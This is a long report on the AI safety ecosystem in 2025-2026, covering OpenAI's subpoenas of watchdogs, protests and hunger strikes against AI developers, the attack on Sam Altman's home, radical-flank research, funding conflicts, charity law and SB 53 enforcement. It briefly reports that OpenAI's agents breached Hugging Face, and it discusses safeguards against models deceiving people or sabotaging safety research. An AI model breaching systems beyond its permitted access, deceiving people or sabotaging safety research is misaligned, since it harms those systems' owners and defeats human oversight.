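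Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. He suggested that making a group uninsurable might be another way to constrain what it says. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this, but losing access to insurance can seriously harm a small nonprofit even if it successfully resists the subpoena. Its directors may be personally exposed if someone sues it, and some will leave if it cannot get insurance.

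The demand for conversations with former employees also threatens a watchdog's access to insiders, who talk to it because they trust it to protect them. Once they learn that the developer has demanded a list of the watchdog's contacts, some will stop talking, even if the watchdog never hands anything over. Journalists have some legal protection for their sources, but a research or advocacy group may not be able to rely on it.

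Evaluators such as METR would face a version of this problem. If two developers that had given METR confidential material sued each other, either might ask METR for what it had learned about the other. A judge could narrow the request or restrict who saw the documents, but METR would still have to pay lawyers and reassure everyone who had confided in it. Staying out of lawsuits would reduce this risk but not remove it, since six of the seven groups received requests despite staying out of Musk's lawsuit.

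The subpoenas did not silence the best-known recipients. Calvin went on to challenge Anthropic, and Whitmer of LASST is helping four nonprofits sue OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. But these recipients had already chosen to fight OpenAI in public. A researcher who in October 2025 was still deciding whether to publish something critical could have read about the sheriff's deputy and the insurers and quietly chosen another project.

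## Do protests and public campaigns help or hurt the cause?

Protesting requires neither a lawyer nor a developer's permission, so it is open to many people who could never bring a lawsuit or test a model. Some people in AI safety welcome protests. Others fear that companies and officials will blame researchers for what protesters do.

### Elmore's case for going public

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, came to AI from animal advocacy. In 2023 she argued that the field was using only half of its available methods. It had relied on the inside game partly because the public used to dismiss AI risk as science fiction, but ChatGPT had changed that. In a poll that August by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted AI development to go slowly. Other polls that year found that between 51% and 61% supported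 a pause.

Her main claim was that outside pressure makes inside work easier. Her example was ARC, whose evaluations team later became METR. If the public were worried enough, she wrote, developers might beg evaluators to examine their models, and evaluators could stop worrying about access. Something like this happened in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access just after the Hugging Face breach became public. But the breach created most of that pressure, and protests may have added very little.

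Elmore also pointed out that animal advocates rarely worry about being blamed for each other's stunts. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a startup, while another group, the Humane League, was attacking Tyson on social media. More radical activists broke into farms at night to film the animals. She thinks companies make promises to moderate groups because dealing with radical ones would be worse.

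She wanted campaigners to demand an indefinite global pause on the most powerful models. The demand is short, hard to misunderstand, and makes developers prove that their products are safe. She thought it would also make smaller proposals look moderate. She conceded that a pause could go wrong if it limited computing power while algorithms kept improving, because the next large model might then be a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. She also worried about partisanship, writing that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might reject it overnight. But she expected AI to become a partisan issue anyway, and hoped that a diverse coalition would limit the damage.

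Elmore cited the campaigns against slavery, for women's votes and for the prohibition of alcohol as evidence that advocacy works. All three got what they asked for, so they can't be used to estimate how often movements fail. They were also slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, but Transformer noted that 20 years passed between their first committee and the law that banned the slave trade, which is longer than many people in AI safety expect to have.

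### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He doubted that complicated arguments about loss of control would draw large crowds to protests. Organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and those people might well take over the movement.

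Leicht's most original argument is that mass movements struggle to change their demands. Nobody yet knows which policies will make AI safe, and the best guess changes as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Small groups of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but supporters of a mass movement often see dropping one as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could count deaths to show progress and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Because a fall in extinction risk isn't visible, leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to show their supporters why a new demand was better.

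Leicht also thought a movement would endanger the real public support and credible experts the field already had. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht believed the opposition succeeded because it looked spontaneous, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it if safety funders had organised it beforehand. He expected opponents to use any group's worst behaviour against every organisation associated with AI safety, especially where they shared funders. He preferred narrow groups such as Encode, which speaks for young people on particular bills.

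Leicht later clarified that he considers democratic engagement important and objects only to building it strategically. That distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because almost every movement has organisers and donors. When Elmore made her case in 2023, she was raising money for little more than her own salary, so her campaign does not look manufactured.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the opposite view in spring 2026. In it, Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argued that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the law. The article also cited a poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Leicht can cite this result as evidence that a popular movement would drop extinction as soon as it could, and McCoy as evidence that people worried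 about extinction need allies to succeed.

### Two groups with different rules

PauseAI wants AI development to stop until it is safe to continue, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban and openly favours civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compared this approach with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

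Stop AI is a tiny group, and according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, it consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Its members chained OpenAI's doors on a Saturday in February 2025, when the offices were closed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

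In 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. She had taught computer science at a college in the city for more than 40 years. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity. Stuart Russell of Berkeley testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted her of all four misdemeanours. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one count on free speech grounds and sentenced her to two weeks in jail, of which she expected to serve one week. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

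After the conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention from the companies to the city's legislators. Russell's part in the trial matters more to research organisations, because he founded one and was willing to help the defence of someone who had blocked a developer's door. An expert can testify that AI is dangerous without approving of the blockade, but a developer might not distinguish between the two.

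### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began their own strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the AI race. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore.

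Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Reichstadter lasted 30 days and got no response from Amodei.

People in the field disagreed about whether the hunger strike outside Anthropic was sensible. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting attention. In the participant's view, Anthropic was clearly not going to be coerced, and the attention would come mostly from people who already agreed with the striker. Others felt that a community should discourage its members from risking their lives for a plan that most of their allies think won't work.

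A defender replied in the LessWrong version of the same discussion that Anthropic was a good target because so many of its employees care about safety, and a man on hunger strike at the entrance might start arguments among them. Scott Alexander worried about shaming the most careful companies, but by this argument they were the right ones to protest against, since only they might listen. There is no public sign that Anthropic changed anything as a result of the hunger strike, though outsiders would probably not hear about arguments among its staff.

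The coverage reached well beyond the field, and at least one person followed the example. On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. Callender wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement and stop training AI altogether. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender also wants Anthropic to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender thinks a strike of 40 days or more would be bad press for Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

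### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that authorities believed came from Sam Kirchner, the other co-founder of Stop AI. The next day the group announced that Kirchner had assaulted one of its members, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Kirchner said he was no longer associated with Stop AI. KQED reported that he had also missed a court hearing on the day of the lockdown, and that a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

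Stop AI acted responsibly by issuing its public warning, even though doing so hurt the reputation for nonviolence that the group depends on. But the episode shows how little control a loosely organised group has over the people it attracts.

The most serious attack so far came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, attempted arson and other charges (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). He also faces federal charges.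 In July the court scheduled a preliminary hearing, and more details about his mental health emerged (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Even so, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) directed readers to a Fortune article about PauseAI and Stop AI, "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". PauseAI bans illegal acts, but it faced the same questions as Stop AI, which plans them. Leicht had predicted this guilt by association.

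His prediction that it would discredit the whole field is less certain. Transformer found that AI safety people condemned the attack while many strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered it. Joking comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but these don't suggest that the public was turning against the cause.

It is also unclear whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely, and one suspect who has not yet been tried is too little evidence to settle the question. A person who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone can justify almost any act to himself. Transformer replied that climate activists have used similarly drastic language for decades without a wave of attacks on oil executives, perhaps because organised politics gave angry people a better alternative.

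Research organisations have responded by being more careful about their language. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired the broadcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips came to light in which he called burning down the developers' labs the "proper reaction" to their race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. CAIS later condemned Anthropic by name, so it evidently accepted public criticism of developers but not talk of arson.

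### Who was protesting in November 2026?

Anthropic's share sale drew several protests, and their organisers wanted quite different things.

| Protest | Organisers | Main grievance | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November, Anthropic's New York offices | Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit | The AI boom could crash the economy | 5 |
| 19 November, Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, morning | Safety advocates and former employees of developers, under the name Stop RSI | Self-improving AI | None reported |
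| 19 November, same place, from noon | Stop AI | All development of advanced AI | 4 |
| 19 November, the Nasdaq building in New York | Stop Funding Billionaires | Risk to retirement savings, and military use of AI | At least 4 |

The first protest was small. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) reports that about a dozen people entered the lobby and one or two dozen more stood outside with signs against the share sale. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the protesters were concerned about financial risk, while the lawsuit that four nonprofits filed three days later was about safety. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that protesters at the Nasdaq feared insiders would sell their shares and leave pension funds with the losses.

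Somebody convinced by these protesters might want Anthropic to be a better investment, or to stay private, and neither would make its models safer. Other recent protests have had equally mixed aims. A woman at a demonstration over OpenAI's military contract told Platformer she was concerned about the water and electricity that data centres use. Common Dreams reported that police arrested 13 people at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington after the climate group Sunrise Movement and two other organisations trained students to resist "tech companies propping up authoritarianism".

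This looks like the mixture of causes Leicht warned about, but nobody has taken over the safety movement. Groups with other causes took up AI for their own reasons, and would probably have done so without PauseAI. At the San Francisco rally, the people who worried most about loss of control still chose the demand. Jacob Coxon, Rob Miles and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, all joined the rally. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement.

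That demand is also some evidence against Leicht's claim about outdated policies. In 2023 campaigners wanted a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and by 2026 they had shifted their focus to self-improvement without much visible infighting. But a few hundred well-informed people can change their minds more easily than a mass movement could.

The rallies are still small. Transformer reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a march in March 2026. Trazzi, who organised it, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported over 100 people in November. Between the two protests, Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience, so getting the public's attention seems much easier than getting people to turn up.

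The headlines in San Francisco were mostly about the arrests. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) led with Reichstadter and three others whom police removed from the doors, although most of the demonstrators had broken no law. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* covered both protests together, and quoted Katja Grace on the danger of giving more power to AI systems when nobody can determine what they want. A casual viewer might not have realised there were two protests, but without the sit-in both might have received less coverage.

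### The radical flank effect

Social scientists have tried to measure how a movement's more extreme members affect support for its moderate ones. They call this the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more because it seemed less radical by comparison, but radical aims did not have this effect.

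The result is a problem for both sides. Leicht fears that extreme tactics will hurt moderates, but in these experiments they helped. Elmore hoped that demanding a global pause would make smaller proposals look moderate, which is a claim about aims rather than tactics. She could still be right about legislation, because the experiments measured support for groups, not policies.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found across six experiments that people supported a movement less when its protests were more harmful or disruptive. Stop AI's tactics might therefore be helping PauseAI while reducing support for Stop AI.

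In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. According to an early summary of the survey, overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

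The change was small, and the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other news that week could have contributed. The two studies also share an author, and most of the team behind the second came from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. Still, their findings agree, and the second study measured people's reactions to an actual disruption that was unpopular.

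In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that social movements could put needed pressure on companies and governments. Cathy Rogers, one of its authors, told Transformer that a radical flank can raise the profile of an issue for everyone, but that violence can tarnish a whole movement. She cited Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were very unpopular. Insulate Britain considered its campaign a failure, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes.

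These lessons come from the climate movement, and there are few comparable experiments on AI protest. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, by a climate activist, warns against simply copying methods from one movement to another.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly separate, but doubts that the public would see AI safety groups that way. Friends of the Earth is more than 50 years old, and most British people can tell it apart from protesters on a motorway, but few people have heard of METR or Redwood Research. The November coverage gives some support to his doubt.

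The studies also measured the opinions of the general public. An evaluator needs the cooperation of a developer's managers far more than public approval, and those managers may react very differently to people who block their doors. Experience so far is fairly reassuring. Anthropic gave METR its best terms in October 2026, after 13 months in which protesters had fasted and marched outside Anthropic's headquarters.

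Finally, attacking someone's home is very different from delaying traffic. The 2022 experiments included descriptions of violence, but reading about an imaginary group is unlikely to feel like reading about a real fire. An official who might have met a safety group in April 2026 could easily have decided to wait a few months.

### What egg campaigns can teach AI campaigners

People who want to pressure AI companies often admire the campaigns for cage-free eggs. Since the mid-2010s, groups such as the Humane League have asked restaurants, hotels and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and used protests and hostile advertising against those that refused. Elmore reported that several people wanted to create a Humane League for AI, which they preferred to the public advocacy she proposed, and she replied that the Humane League holds protests.

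These campaigns won many promises. Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for each dollar spent. The range is wide partly because it was hard to know how many companies would keep their word. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run such campaigns, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. Campaigners compiled that figure, and it excludes pledges that were not yet due. Still, about 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages by 2024, up from well under a tenth a decade or so earlier, although state laws also contributed to the increase.

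AI developers have a worse record with voluntary promises. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally. The difference probably has more to do with what the companies promised than with their characters.

A cage-free pledge covers a specific product and usually has a deadline. A hotel can afford it because eggs are a small part of its costs and its rivals face the same campaign. Callender's demands would end Anthropic's business. A hunger strike, however long, can't embarrass a company into agreeing to that, because refusing would hurt the company far less. Stop AI has the same problem, as does PauseAI if it hopes to persuade a company rather than a government.

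Some AI campaigners ask for less. At the March 2026 march, protesters wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other developer did the same. This promise would require almost nothing of a company today, so a company might well make it, and it could make a treaty slightly easier to negotiate. But the company might never have to change anything, because its rivals might never agree. Campaigners could achieve more by demanding modest changes with a deadline, such as publishing a full risk report before each release or letting evaluators disclose every redaction.

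The egg campaigners also chose their targets cleverly, mostly pressing companies that buy eggs, which could switch suppliers, and leaving the egg farmers, who had much more to lose, to follow the market. AI campaigners usually press developers directly. The closest equivalent to the egg campaign would be to press banks, universities or software companies to buy only from developers that meet certain safety conditions. The financial protesters in New York came closer to this than the safety advocates in San Francisco because they addressed investors, but they had no visible effect on the sale.

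Checking compliance is the hardest part of the egg campaigns to copy. Anyone can read an egg box, and auditors can visit a barn, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models are helping to design their successors. Even METR, with access to internal data, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If protesters ever won a promise to stop recursive self-improvement, they would need an evaluator inside the company to check whether it was keeping that promise.

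## How do these judgements shape which interventions are pursued?

Even donors who favour public pressure have a reason to fund evaluators, who can check whether developers keep their promises. Donors have spent much more on research and testing than on public pressure.

### What funders have paid for

Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The published funding figures for groups that sue, expose or protest against developers are far smaller.

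| Organisation | Main approach | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests developers' models with their consent | $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Technical research, some of it with developers | $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Research and advocacy | $2.8 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round |
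| PauseAI US | Lawful protest and lobbying | $440,000 annual budget |
| LASST | Litigation | $278,000 in the same fund's 2024 round and $150,000 in 2025 |
| The Midas Project | Watchdog | $31,000 in the 2024 round |

These figures mix grants, promises and a budget, so the ratios between them are rough. But the gap is too large for the higher cost of testing models to explain it fully.

Funders also differ. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, gave LASST somewhat more than the $204,000 it gave METR. For 2025, Longterm Wiki records a $100,000 outright grant to LASST and a $50,000 matching pledge. Together these were about 0.4% of the $34.92 million the fund expected to distribute, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

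The fund's method may help unusual applicants. About a dozen recommenders assess applications in three separate tracks. In 2024 the main track accounted for $266,000 of LASST's money and the other two for almost nothing, so LASST did not have to convince every recommender. A foundation whose staff must agree on a grant could easily have turned LASST down.

PauseAI US has had less success with large funders. Holly Elmore claims in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests. PauseAI US had earlier told donors in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that the foundation "will not fund us for political reasons".

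This is Elmore's account of somebody else's motives, and she offers no document to support it. One reader offered a more mundane explanation, which is that people disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside developers, and how likely disaster is. A funder could reject PauseAI on any of these grounds without caring about Anthropic's share price. Another reader asked what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost.

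Elmore has a fair complaint about such requests for evidence. She says that people in effective altruism stayed away from her protests, then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss her strategy. An organisation with three staff will struggle to produce the record a cautious funder wants, and without funding it probably won't grow.

Individual donors can take more risks. In November 2024, one donor who had long favoured animal welfare published their reasons for switching to AI policy. In the donor's rough model, money for policy did about three times as much good as money for technical research. This advantage grew to more than a thousandfold under somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, and vanished if researchers had about an even chance of making AI safe without government help. The donor admitted choosing policy before building the model. They also preferred working against AI companies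 to cooperating with them.

The cooperative default affects careers as well as grants. Elmore says she had to leave her job at Rethink Priorities to pursue PauseAI, and eventually lost a community she loved. In 2026 a barrister with more than ten years' experience in litigation and human rights published an appeal for lawyers to join AI safety. The barrister suggested drafting laws, designing enforcement schemes and educating legislators, among other tasks, but not suing developers. Few young lawyers will consider such lawsuits as a career in AI safety if even a litigator does not suggest them.

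### Funders with a stake in developers

Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" (Forbes India, *Change agents*). Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million that November.

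A New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reports that a spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz, who had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". That is an odd remark from Anthropic's loyal protector on the day of its share sale, but it does little to explain why his foundation turned Elmore down three years earlier.

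Moving the shares to a nonprofit stops Moskovitz from profiting personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky observed that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The new policy says that such reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a grant from an employee might influence a reviewer almost as much as a financial interest would.

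Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR once accepted some donations from developers' employees, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half its funding. Its current ban on such donations will cost it more as those employees get richer.

AI wealth is likely to increase philanthropic funding substantially. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the share sale price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

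Much of this money will presumably go to global health and other causes. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would get little of the rest, and quoted a forum user's prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

They could hesitate without being cynical. A court order that froze Anthropic's models would probably cut the value of its shares, and so of the gifts its employees had planned. Somebody who expects to give away $50 million in shares can honestly believe that the money will do more good than the order would. Neither that donor nor anyone else will find it easy to tell whether the belief is sound or merely convenient.

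### What American charity law allows

Tax law also affects which interventions each group pursues. LASST is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a kind of charity to which Americans can make tax-deductible donations. Such a charity cannot support or oppose candidates for public office. It can lobby legislators, but not as a substantial part of its activities.

Because "substantial" is vague, most such charities can choose a test based on spending instead. This lets them spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly charitable spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. They can use at most a quarter of this allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. A charity that spent $440,000 a year, like PauseAI US, could spend up to $88,000 on lobbying, including up to $22,000 on appeals to the public.

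A group that wants to lobby beyond these limits can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), such as the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, but donations to it are not tax-deductible. Someone in the discussion of METR's fundraising pointed out that many grantmakers give only or mainly to charities, so individual donors may find neglected opportunities among 501(c)(4) groups.

None of this prevents a charity from suing. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and a charity that sues is asking a court to apply the law. Filing an amicus brief or writing to ask an attorney general to enforce an existing statute is not lobbying either. The main condition is that the case must serve the charity's public purpose rather than enrich a private person. Tax law therefore does not explain why foundations give so little to litigation, though it may explain why they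 avoid some lobbying groups.

Civil disobedience, unlike litigation, can disqualify an organisation from tax exemption. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that an antiwar group could not be tax-exempt because it urged demonstrators to break local laws. Stop AI would have trouble getting charitable status with its present methods, but an organisation that filed ten lawsuits against OpenAI could keep its charitable status.

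### How LASST works alongside evaluators

Evaluators can keep their access while other organisations sue, and LASST is the clearest case of a safety group built for litigation. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator at the firm Quinn Emanuel, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

LASST does not sue anyone in most of the work it describes on its fundraising page. Besides its work for Not For Private Gain, it helped write Encode's brief in Musk's case against OpenAI. It read xAI's corporate filings and found that the company was no longer a public benefit corporation, although xAI had told at least one court that it was. It files public records requests and follows cases that might set useful precedents, such as one on whether a company is liable for what its AI agents do. It also works on biology, and organised virologists and other scientists to file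 briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19.

A technical research group would find much of this work difficult, and an evaluator might find it awkward, but none of it requires a developer's permission.

LASST's brief in xAI's case against California shows how the arrangement can help everyone. American courts apply a fairly lenient test to laws that make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their products. LASST argued that a summary of training data is this kind of information, and that disclosure is the "lightest touch" kind of AI regulation, as S.T.O.P. explains. If the Ninth Circuit applied a stricter test, California would need a much stronger justification for its law.

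According to the press release that 01net published, the ruling will also have direct consequences for SB 53. Evaluators use the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, so they would benefit if LASST won. The signatories named in the press release include Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and Stuart Russell, but no evaluator. An employee of the Future of Life Institute signed in a personal capacity.

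Evaluators may have had reason to be cautious about signing, though defending a disclosure law would have been a small risk and perhaps nobody asked them. Two of the signatories, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, were among the nonprofits that sued five developers in November. If an evaluator had signed in the summer, its recent partners would have been trying to shut down the work of the companies that gave it access.

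Other litigation nonprofits specialise in cases where AI products have already hurt people. Tech Justice Law relies on established doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection. In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology says it has helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google over psychological and social harms. These groups have less trouble than LASST finding injured plaintiffs.

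### Who checks that developers obey SB 53?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the state has no systematic way of checking whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

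The Midas Project has taken on some of the checking. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

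OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI may be right about what it meant to promise, but a company that writes its own rules should not have every ambiguity in them resolved in its favour.

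The Midas Project's September complaint is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

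Tyler Johnston's tiny organisation made both complaints from published documents. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have been able to find out whether the missing safeguards or ratings existed privately, but it would have been less free to complain, because it would have had to accuse its host of breaking the law, possibly on the basis of confidential information.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), which reported no claim under SB 53. The Midas Project may have made officials more suspicious of OpenAI, but California would probably have sued anyway because of the Hugging Face breach.

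### When outsiders see a single network

This division of labour works only if developers and the public can tell the groups apart, which is harder when the groups share donors. Tallinn's money has supported METR, LASST and the Center for AI Safety, as well as Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares, who signed the statement against Anthropic in 2026, among the people who advised on the fund's 2025 grants. A suspicious developer could conclude that its evaluators and the lawyers opposing it in court work for the same people. OpenAI has already used subpoenas to ask its critics about their donors.

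Personal ties also link the adversarial groups. One supporter raised money online for both LASST and the Midas Project, explaining that friends ran them. The appeal had brought in $490 from five people.

The best-known attack on the network so far came from the opposite direction, in a post on X by the writer Kevin Bass that drew nearly five million views. Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably. He also accused the same donors of paying for journalism that exaggerates the danger of AI. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check whether this was true. Berger denied that the shares had gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of supporters does not name that foundation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds.

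The allegation also fits poorly with METR's conduct, since METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once. But a reader who sees only a diagram of donors will not know that. Because of the same few funders, METR could lose public credibility for seeming too close to Anthropic and lose access for seeming too close to Anthropic's enemies.

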